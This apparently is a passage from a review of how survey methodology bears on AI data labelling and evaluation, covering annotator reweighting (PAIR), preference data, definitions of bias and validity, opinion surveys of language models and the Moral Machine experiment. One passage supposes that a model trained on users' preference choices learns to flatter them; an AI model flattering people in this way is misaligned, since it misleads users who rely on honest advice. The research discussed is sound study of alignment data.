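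Once labelling has begun, developers can give each annotator the items in a different random order so that no single order tilts all the labels in the same direction, although order effects remain. They can record how long people spend on each screen and ask those who rush to slow down. In surveys, such prompts worked without making people quit. Developers can also insert test items with known answers. Contested questions of value have no known answers, so test items in those tasks can catch inattention but not a misunderstanding of the question.

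The advice on "don't know" options is less settled. Survey researchers have argued for years over whether the option encourages lazy respondents to skip the effort of answering or lets people without an opinion say so. In a labelling experiment that offered it to half the annotators, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Eckman and her co-authors take this as a sign that the option does no harm, but it could also mean that people without an opinion seldom admit it. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which people answer questions they have no view on, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and paid annotators have at least as much reason to do so.

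Eckman and her co-authors also ask developers to publish their instructions, examples and question wording, along with information about the annotators. They base this proposal on a scheme that the American Association for Public Opinion Research started in 2014, in which members disclose how they collect their data. Polling companies in the scheme have had better results than others. That doesn't prove that disclosure improves polls, since careful companies may be more willing to disclose. Eckman and her co-authors treat disclosure only as a marker of quality.

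Much of this advice is based on evidence from surveys rather than from labelling. For example, the authors knew of no research on whether simpler instructions produce better labels. They propose joint research to fill these gaps. Social scientists would offer hypotheses about why people answer as they do, and machine-learning researchers would train models to test whether the differences in their answers matter.

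In active learning, an algorithm chooses the next item for an annotator to label by estimating which one would improve the model most. It doesn't account for how earlier items may affect the annotator's judgment. Showing items in random order would avoid that problem but defeat the purpose of active learning. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest designing algorithms that weigh both the benefit to the model and the effects of order on the annotator, which neither field could easily do alone. They also want experiments on why annotators trust pre-filled answers too much. Possible causes include pay that rewards speed, belief in the machine's authority, and mental shortcuts, and each would need a different remedy.

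They also propose studying what motivates people to become annotators, because the motive can be linked to the labels. In their example, a keen cyclist who is fed up with cars in bike lanes may be more likely both to sign up to label photographs of bike-lane violations and to see a violation in an unclear photograph. The labels will then contain more violations than the public would see.

### Copying the labels of under-represented groups

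Developers could deal with the cyclists by recruiting a wider range of people, but many people have no interest in labelling data. They could also train annotators to judge alike, but this is expensive and, on questions of value, removes the differences of opinion that the data should contain. The remaining option is to accept the annotators who came and adjust their influence.

Survey researchers do this by weighting. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data*, adapted the idea to machine learning under the name Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). The method has four steps:

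1. Find out which characteristics of annotators affect their labels on the task in question.
2. Record these characteristics for every annotator, and look up how common they are in the population, for example in a census.
3. Calculate a weight for each group, which is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators.
4. Copy the labels from under-represented groups until the training set has the same proportions as the population.

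Suppose that a population consists half of younger and half of older people, but that eight of a developer's ten annotators are younger and only two are older. Over a set of borderline texts, the younger annotators answer "offensive" 30% of the time and the older ones 50%. The developer's raw estimate is

$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 34\%$$

The weight of a younger annotator is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weight of an older one is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights, each group contributes half of the result:

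$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 40\%$$

Each label from an older annotator has four times the weight of a younger annotator's, so it should appear in the training set four times. Every text then has eight labels from younger people and eight from older people. A model trained on these labels will tend towards 40%, and the developer doesn't have to change the training program.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested PAIR on the 3,000 tweets from the experiment on screen designs, but with simulated annotators. For each tweet, they calculated the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. They then simulated two equally common types of annotator, whose chances of calling the tweet offensive were up to 30 percentage points below and above that share. For example, if half the real annotators found a tweet offensive, a difference of 20 points from that share gives one type a 30% chance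 of calling it offensive and the other a 70% chance.

The balanced training set had six labels per tweet from each type. To make an unbalanced set, the team deleted half the labels from the more easily offended type, leaving three per tweet. For the example tweet, this lowers the expected share of "offensive" labels from 50% to about 43%. A second unbalanced set had nine labels per tweet from the less easily offended type and three from the other, which lowers the expected share to 40%. PAIR copies the three labels in the first unbalanced set, which brings the expected share back to 50%. The team then trained RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on each set.

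For offensive language, PAIR worked about as well as having the missing annotators. The team measured the average distance between a model's predicted probability and the share of balanced labels that were "offensive". This error grew for the unbalanced sets as the two types of annotator differed more, but stayed low for the balanced and copied sets. The results for hate speech were unclear because it was so rare that many tweets already had a probability near zero, which could not be lowered further for the less easily offended type. When the team kept only tweets that divided the original annotators, the pattern was the same for both categories.

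PAIR made little difference to F1, a common score for yes-or-no predictions, as the example with younger and older annotators would suggest. The model's verdict is "not offensive" whether it puts the probability at 34% or 40%, so a developer who checks only the verdicts would miss the effect of the annotators' ages. A reward model's scores, however, depend on the probability itself. If the same percentages described how often people prefer one answer to another, the gap between the two answers' scores would be −0.66 without weighting and −0.41 with it. A language model trained on the unweighted scores would avoid the less popular answer more strongly than the public's views justify.

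### What copying cannot repair

The simulation was a favourable test because the annotators differed only by type, and the researchers knew each annotator's type and each type's exact share of the population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real developers rarely know which characteristics affect the labels. If the labels actually differ between religious and secular people, balancing the annotators by age will help only to the extent that age and religion are correlated. Annotators also sometimes give false information about themselves, and a developer who relies on it will copy the wrong people's labels.

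Copying adds no information about the older half of the population. In the example, the developer still has only two older annotators, and if one of them has an unusual opinion, it counts four times in training. Survey statisticians estimate this loss by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 1 and 4, this is 16² / 40 = 6.4, so the ten annotators provide about as much information as 6.4 from a balanced sample. Copying therefore reduces the bias but makes the estimate less precise. It also cannot correct the bias if no older people took part.

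The two older annotators must also resemble the older people who didn't take part. Matching the census on age doesn't ensure this, because seventy-year-olds who label texts on a crowdworking platform are probably more used to the internet than most people their age and may have seen more abuse there.

Copying labels also can't correct errors caused by the layout of the screen. If design A discourages people from ticking a second box, four copies of a label contain the same error as one. Some evidence suggests that careless or unstable answers aren't concentrated in particular groups, and if so, no choice of weights could remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to use annotators' demographics, ideology, psychology and behaviour to predict which of them would contradict themselves, but these factors explained almost none of the variation.

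### Tests on preference data

The experiments on tweets used plain labels, while developers of current language models mostly ask people to compare or rate answers. Whether the same effects occur with comparisons and ratings is partly an open question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among its unsolved problems whether the effect of a user interface can be measured in preference data, and whether labelling for a long time changes labellers' preferences.

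Developers believe that how they collect data matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that performance improved substantially on every benchmark when the training data were well structured, verified and guided by clear instructions. This result combines several improvements, so the gain from clear instructions alone is unknown. Even with clear instructions, a language model and human curators working together matched the original human labels for 87% of uncontroversial comparisons but only 77% of potentially controversial ones.

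Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, isolated the effect of the question's wording. They also avoided the main weakness of the tweet experiment, the lack of a true answer, by teaching participants a simple game with fixed rules. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, and the researchers used an algorithm to infer the rules from those choices. They could then check the result against the actual rules.

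Such an algorithm has to assume something about how people choose. It may assume they prefer the path that earned more points, or the one with fewer bad decisions. The two criteria can conflict, as when a path picks up coins while heading away from the destination. One group of participants answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group said which path had "better immediate outcomes", and a third group said which path reflected "better decision-making".

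The wording about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices towards counting points. The wording about decisions had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In both cases, an algorithm whose assumption matched the question learned rules good enough for nearly perfect play more often than it did from answers to the neutral question. So changing a few words in a question can make a model better reflect what people meant. However, each group had only nine people, and the researchers judged the improvement in learning by comparing curves rather than by a statistical test. In a follow-up that added some randomness to the game, a question written to encourage one way of choosing significantly encouraged a different one.

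Survey methodologists usually try to find wording that doesn't push respondents, but Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors push them on purpose so that their answers suit the algorithm. That is defensible when the participants all know the same rules and the only issue is how to communicate them. It would be riskier for questions about values, because the developer couldn't check whether the wording had changed how people express their values or the values themselves. The method is also aimed at tasks with many steps. In current training, people mostly judge single answers from a language model, and for these the different assumptions about how people choose are largely equivalent.

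For evidence on language models, Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing datasets for annotators who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of answers from language models, they found 683 near-identical pairs. In about a fifth of these, the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests were, and some requests had the same meaning in different words. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the scores were more than 30 points apart.

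These figures cover only three pairs of equivalent requests, and the wording varied only in the requests, while the question put to the annotators stayed the same. Inattention may also explain some of the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers would give a better reward model.

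Instead of having people rate individual answers, a developer can also ask them what they care about, such as accuracy or brevity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the two approaches, again in PRISM. People's stated priorities corresponded to the qualities they perceived in the answers they rated, but on average had almost no relation to the text features that the researchers used as proxies for those qualities. Requests about length, however, matched the weight that people gave to length in their ratings. A developer can therefore probably rely on a request for short answers, but learns little about what text to write from a request for "helpful" ones.

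## What do the two fields mean by bias, validity and representativeness?

A survey methodologist and a machine-learning engineer may agree that a dataset should be representative and free of bias, but build different datasets because they mean different things by those terms.

Even "value alignment" has no settled meaning. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers that had appeared by November 2023 and called their definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some authors meant that a machine should pursue the same mathematical objective as a person, others wrote about fitting norms to values, and some gave no definition. Papers without a definition are probably more common than the review suggests, because its screening favoured papers that tried to define the term.

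*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. It finds that researchers often use "instructions", "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, and says that unclear definitions hamper collaboration between fields. McKinlay and colleagues likewise describe inconsistent terms as a barrier to a shared understanding of the problem. This is plausible, but the reviewers read papers and did not watch teams at work, so they have better evidence that researchers use terms inconsistently than that this hampers collaboration.

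In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values. The figure is approximate, since pairs of readers agreed on this question only about 75% of the time. The team built its sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human judgments, so the sample mostly covers one branch of alignment research.

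### Bias and noise

Survey researchers use "bias" to mean a survey's average error, but machine-learning researchers use the word in several other ways. In learning theory, it is the error of a model too simple to capture the pattern in its data. In research on fairness, it is a harmful slant, such as a model's tendency to assume that nurses are women. In tests of language models, it can be a model's tendency to choose an option because of its position or label.

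In the earlier case, the public is evenly divided between the plain and the chatty weather answers, but 80% of annotators choose the plain one. A small reward model trained on their choices predicts 70%. Someone reports that the model is biased, and an engineer who takes the word in its learning-theory sense replaces the model with a larger one. The new model predicts 80%, which matches the annotators but is further from the public's 50%. A survey researcher would have kept the original model and recruited other annotators or reweighted the annotators' choices.

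The two fields also use "noise" differently. Survey researchers use it for random variation, as when a person scores the same answer 60 today and 70 tomorrow. Machine-learning researchers often call a label noisy if it differs from the supposedly correct one, and a common remedy is to take a majority vote. If ten people judge a joke about wheelchair users, the three who use wheelchairs might find it demeaning while the other seven don't. A majority vote treats the three as mistaken, and a model trained on the result learns that the joke is harmless. Asking everyone again a week later would help separate careless answers from real disagreement, because careless answers are more likely to change than considered opinions.

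Smart and colleagues' own readers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. The team accepted that its questions might have caused the disagreement, but also argued that the readers were not interchangeable, and left some disagreements unresolved.

### Representative data

Survey researchers call a sample representative of a particular population, and justify this by how they selected people or weighted the responses. Engineers often call data representative when the data resemble the inputs a model will receive in use. A developer might therefore collect comparisons of answers to a random sample of real requests and believe the data represent the users. If 5% of users send half the requests, half the data will reflect what those few people ask about. Even a perfect sample of requests does not settle who should judge the answers.

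Many alignment papers give too little information for anyone to check whether their raters are representative. According to Smart and colleagues, 91% of 94 papers did not say which group's values a model should follow. Only 29 gave the number of people who rated answers, usually fewer than 100, although some of the others used AI systems as raters instead. If a paper doesn't name a population, a survey researcher can't judge how well 100 raters represent it.

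### Validity and ground truth

Engineers usually validate a model by testing it on labelled examples kept out of training. A good result means the model can predict the labels. Survey researchers also ask whether the labels capture the concept they are meant to measure, which they call construct validity. In the experiment on hate speech, for example, the single-screen design produced the fewest hate speech labels. A developer who used that design to collect both the training and test labels could get a high score without noticing that the design had affected them.

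Engineers call the labels in such a test "ground truth". The term suits a question with a definite answer, such as whether a photograph shows a stop sign. Survey researchers can sometimes check answers too, for instance by comparing what people say about voting with official records. But no record exists of what someone really thinks about abortion, and a survey result is a measurement with errors.

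*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) calls countries' scores on six cultural dimensions "ground truth" and measures how far language models' answers are from them. Treating an average as the correct answer can mislead a developer. If half a country answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, the average is 3, even though nobody chose 3. A model that always answers 3 would get a perfect score.

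The study itself also found that the models gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. Such a model appears to understand any country whose own score is near the middle. The researchers concluded that distance from the ground truth was not a sufficient test and adjusted their measure for the models' tendency to give the same answer for every country.

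### Values and preferences

In survey research, a preference concerns particular options, while a value is a broader standard, such as honesty or security, that guides many choices. Researchers usually measure a value with several questions because any one choice can have many causes. In alignment research, a preference is often just a recorded choice between two answers. Smart and colleagues judged that 82% of the papers they sampled used preferences as a stand-in for values, though the four works from which they built the sample made a high share likely.

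People's preferences can conflict with their values. A user who shows a business plan to two chatbots may prefer the one that praises it and still believe that advisers should be honest. If the developer treats that choice as evidence of the user's values, the model learns to flatter.

Shen and colleagues, drawing partly on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish six goals that an AI system could have. The example in the last column, in which an employee asks for an angry resignation letter, is invented.

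| Goal | What the system does | What it might do with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Write an angry letter |
| Intentions | What the person means it to do | Write a letter that makes the manager take the complaint seriously |
| Preferences | What the person's behaviour reveals they prefer | Write a harsh letter, because the person chose harsh drafts before |
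| Desires | What the person would want if rational and informed | Suggest waiting until another employer has made an offer |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Argue against resigning, if staying would be better for them |
| Values | What people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it | Leave out an accusation that is unfair to a colleague |

Preference data are direct evidence only of preferences. Shen and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, and that their preferences adapt to their circumstances. They still regard values as the best goal available, but someone has to decide which values count and who gets to choose them. A survey can measure what people think about both questions, but it cannot settle either.

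### Opinion polls for language models

All of these terms matter when researchers give opinion surveys to language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a dataset built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from 15 polls in which the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, asked thousands of Americans about subjects such as guns, privacy and health. The team used Pew's weights to calculate the share of people who chose each answer, both among all respondents and within 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

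A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The team showed a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. They could then compare the model's distribution of answers with people's.

Most of the questions have options that run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". The team therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option costs 1. For options in order, the distance and the resulting score are

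$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_{\text{people}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k) \right| \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here N is the number of options, and F(k) is the share of answers that fall on the first k. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. Suppose people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options, and three hypothetical models answer the same question.

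| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Model certain of "a fair amount" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Model certain of "not at all" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

For the model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the running totals are 0, 1 and 1, compared with 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for people. The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.73. This model scores better than the one that puts all its probability on "not at all" because its answer is closer to what most people said. A simpler measure that ignores the order of the options might not show this difference. But the even spread gets the best score of the three,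 and a model could produce it whatever the question was.

Santurkar and colleagues averaged such scores over all the questions and called the result representativeness. It measures only how similar two sets of answers are, which differs from the survey meaning because the model isn't a sample drawn from a population.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer in opinion to the whole population than any of the models were. Training with human feedback seemed to make OpenAI's models less representative and to shift them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people. The clearest case was text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Its opinions scored 0.72 for similarity to those of liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. An older model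 without such training, ada, scored 0.80 and 0.81. Developers have long since replaced all nine models, so these scores describe only older systems.

Santurkar and colleagues presented OpinionQA as a way to examine models and warned developers against optimising for a high score, because a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also share the public's prejudices.

### The same method in other countries

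Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They averaged people's answers within each country and compared them with the answers of one Anthropic model. Their measure was based on the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution of answers with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options.

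The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The annotators may therefore have been fairly representative of Americans, but people elsewhere also use such models.

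The averages don't show the large differences on single questions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more similar to that country's on average, but it sometimes produced a stereotype. About 31% of Russians answered that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when told to answer as a Russian. Asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of the countries where people speak these languages.

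Both projects drew on survey research more than they collaborated with survey researchers. Pew's researchers wrote the questions and collected the answers used in OpinionQA, but researchers at Stanford and Columbia wrote the paper. They thanked Hazel Markus, a social psychologist at Stanford, for early discussions about using surveys to study values in models. GlobalOpinionQA was written entirely by Anthropic researchers and includes a notice that Pew bears no responsibility for the paper's analysis. It also concedes that the surveys have limited construct validity when the respondent is a model, because they were written for people.

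### Do the answers measure opinions?

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, tested how much language models' answers depend on the labels and order of the options. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

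All the models had what the researchers call A-bias, a tendency to favour or avoid the option labelled "A" regardless of its content. The smaller models favoured "A" particularly strongly. People also tend to favour the first option in some surveys, but the models' preference for the letter remained even when "A" was no longer first. Reversing the options for a person's sex could make the early model GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population or a mostly male one.

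Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore shuffled the options, as survey researchers do, and averaged each model's answers over many orders. For models trained only to predict text, the averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Models trained further to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 was the model most similar to people, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

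A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options can appear politically sympathetic to a group. In the example with four options, such a model scores 0.83 for a population that divides 40, 30, 20 and 10%. It would score 1 for a group that is evenly divided and 0.70 for one that divides 70, 10, 10 and 10%. It therefore seems to represent the evenly divided group best, although its answers reflect no information about either group.

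Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models trained only on text best matched people who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and that models poorly matched people who were over 65 or widowed. In the reanalysis, the well-matched groups gave answers closest to an even spread, and the poorly matched groups gave answers furthest from it.

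Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options, and reported that their results held. The two findings are compatible. Shuffling removes the effect of the letter "A", but if the model's answers are then spread evenly across the options, the same groups will still rank highest. This explanation fits three of the largest chat models in the reanalysis less well. Those models, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, did not follow the pattern before shuffling, so the problem may not be the same for every newer model.

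### Retests on later models

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five more capable models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, either reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

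This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say which country a model resembles. It does not prove that models lack consistent opinions, because people's answers also depend on how researchers ask, and Khan and colleagues did not test people with the same format changes.

The team also studied models' behaviour instead of their stated opinions, by asking them to rate cover letters written in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models to give reasons before rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did asking them to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues consider these roles too similar to justify different ratings, but people in these roles might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

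Telling the models to answer as people from particular countries did not work well either. With a standard prompt, the average distance between models and people was about six times the distance between people in different countries. A prompt that the team optimised on human answers reduced the ratio to about two, so by this measure people's answers were still closer, on average, to those of another country than to a model's imitation of them.

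The response format can also determine the conclusion on more serious subjects. Mazeika and others forced models to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but on a five-point scale with one, it chose "no preference" every time.

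Survey researchers similarly disagree about whether to offer people a "don't know" option. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply. But the forced choices are poor evidence that it has a settled ranking, and at most suggest how it would behave if it had to choose.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) has more reassuring results for models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Reversing the order of options written out in full had a statistically significant effect in only one of four analyses. Using indexed options had a significant effect in all four, but the effect was small compared with the differences between models. The largest effect of a format was about 0.26 on the study's scale, compared with about 1.3 for the largest difference between a model and the reference model. A researcher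 who wants to simulate survey answers may therefore gain more from a better model than from a better format. But format effects of this size could still matter to someone who wants to know whether a model is slightly closer to Brazilians or to Germans.

The critics don't want to abandon surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still see public survey data as a promising way to test models, and Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend inviting others to try to overturn the findings by changing the method. The scores of GPT-4o and its contemporaries do not carry over to the models of late 2026, so the same precautions would apply to tests of those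 models.

Survey researchers have played some part in this dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues thank Frauke Kreuter and her laboratory in Munich for discussing an early draft. They also cite a 2024 paper by a team that included Kreuter and Barbara Plank, which found that the probabilities a model gives to the option letters often don't match the answer it writes in text. OpinionQA treats those probabilities as the model's opinion, so this finding challenges the method at an earlier step than the effect of option order does.

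### Evaluation as measurement

Better formatting can make a model's answers more stable, but it can't show what those answers measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach, Meera Desai and colleagues argue that AI evaluation in general has this problem. Concepts such as "stereotype" and "reasoning" are abstract and disputed, like "democracy" and "ideology", which social scientists have measured for decades. Most of the paper's authors, including Wallach, work at Microsoft Research.

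They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It separates the broad idea behind a term, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Systematise the concept. The researchers choose the groups that matter, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decide how the signs add up to a measurement.
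2. Operationalise it. The researchers choose who will count the signs, which could be sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers. They write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators and run a pilot.
3. Apply the instruments. The researchers specify which outputs of the AI system they want to draw conclusions about, take a sample of them and measure it.
4. Interrogate the results. The researchers look for evidence that both the definition and the instruments are valid, and revise them if necessary.

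Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often build an instrument to measure a broad concept without first defining the concept precisely. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only general definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype. If they disagreed with each other, the score combines several concepts, and using more crowdworkers wouldn't fix that.

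The last step involves seven kinds of validity. The right-hand column below applies them to opinion surveys of language models instead of demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | What researchers ask | Example for a survey of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Is the probability of a letter a plausible sign of an opinion? |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Do the poll questions cover the opinions that appear in ordinary conversations with the model? |
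| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Does the model give the same answer in its own words? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Does the score reflect a group's views, or only how evenly the group is divided? |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what researchers already know? | Does a model trained on one party's speeches score closer to that party's voters? |
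| Predictive | Does it predict related behaviour? | Does the score predict the model's advice on a political question? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | Would a developer who raised the score also teach the model common prejudices? |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in effect showed that the early scores had poor discriminant validity. The mismatch between option letters and written answers is evidence of poor convergent validity. A robustness check that only shuffles the options could miss both problems.

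Systematising the concept would also clear up part of the argument over GPT-4o. "The opinions of a model" can mean the answers it gives when forced to choose, the answers it gives when it can stay neutral, the slant of its ordinary answers, or how well it imitates a group. Each needs a different test, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The results from the forced-choice scale and the scale with a neutral option contradict each other only if both scales are meant to measure the same thing.

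Wallach and colleagues warn against giving AI systems tests written for people, such as questionnaires, without first working out what the tests would measure. They argue for a procedure but don't test whether teams that follow it produce better evaluations. They also set no threshold at which a measure becomes valid enough, although they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

The procedure doesn't require a machine-learning team to consult social scientists, but the paper recommends doing so for concepts closely tied to people and society, especially when defining the concept and checking validity. Members of the groups concerned can help at both stages. In one of the paper's examples, they point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". An engineer who tested a classifier only against labels based on the original list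 would not find this omission.

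## What do joint datasets show about disagreement over how AI should answer?

The polls that researchers have used to judge the opinions of language models are about guns, privacy or democracy, and reveal little about what people want an AI system to do. In three projects, researchers asked people this directly, first about self-driving cars and then, in the two later projects, about chatbots.

### The Moral Machine

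In June 2016, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to click on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million such decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

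Visitors saw 13 accidents per session. One was entirely random, and the program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two testing each of six attributes: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, number, and species (humans or pets). The program also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

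This randomness allowed the team to use conjoint analysis, which works out how much each feature of a package counts when people choose only between whole packages. For age, the team calculated

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

averaged over all the other attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users spare the young 90% of the time when only the young are crossing legally, and 60% of the time when only the elderly are. If the two situations are equally common, users spare the young 75% of the time and the elderly 25%, and ΔP is 0.50. If the young were the jaywalkers in three quarters of the accidents, the same users would produce a ΔP of 0.35. The weight of an attribute therefore depends partly on which combinations the designers chose to show.

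The real figure for age was 0.49, so users who had to choose between young and old spared the young about three times in four. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Germany's official 2017 guidelines for self-driving cars forbid any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that governments should follow the public's preference on age.

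The team then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing the young and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. The clusters are based on standardised scores, which show only how a country compares with the others, so a low score for sparing the young doesn't mean that people there spared the old.

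Differences between demographic groups were smaller. About 493,000 users answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more.

### Self-selected visitors and forced choices

The Moral Machine's users were people who heard about the website and chose to visit it, not a representative sample. Of those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. The estimated preference for sparing younger people over older people has a standard error of 0.0008, but this measures only random error, not bias from who chose to take part. A large sample doesn't remove that bias. The *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its 1936 poll and still predicted the wrong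 winner of the US presidential election.

Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered by weighting their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education. Only the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. This suggests that those four traits did little to skew the American results. The check doesn't cover other ways in which people who play with moral dilemmas online differ from the general population, or countries with barely 100 respondents.

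The team's other defence is that the results fit what social scientists already know about culture. The further a country is from the United States on a measure based on the World Values Survey, the more its users' choices differed from those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). Pure noise would not produce this pattern, but a sample of young, educated men in every country could. The correlation is therefore better evidence that countries differ than that any country's figures describe its whole population. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. They had accepted a self-selected sample because recruiting representative ones in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible.

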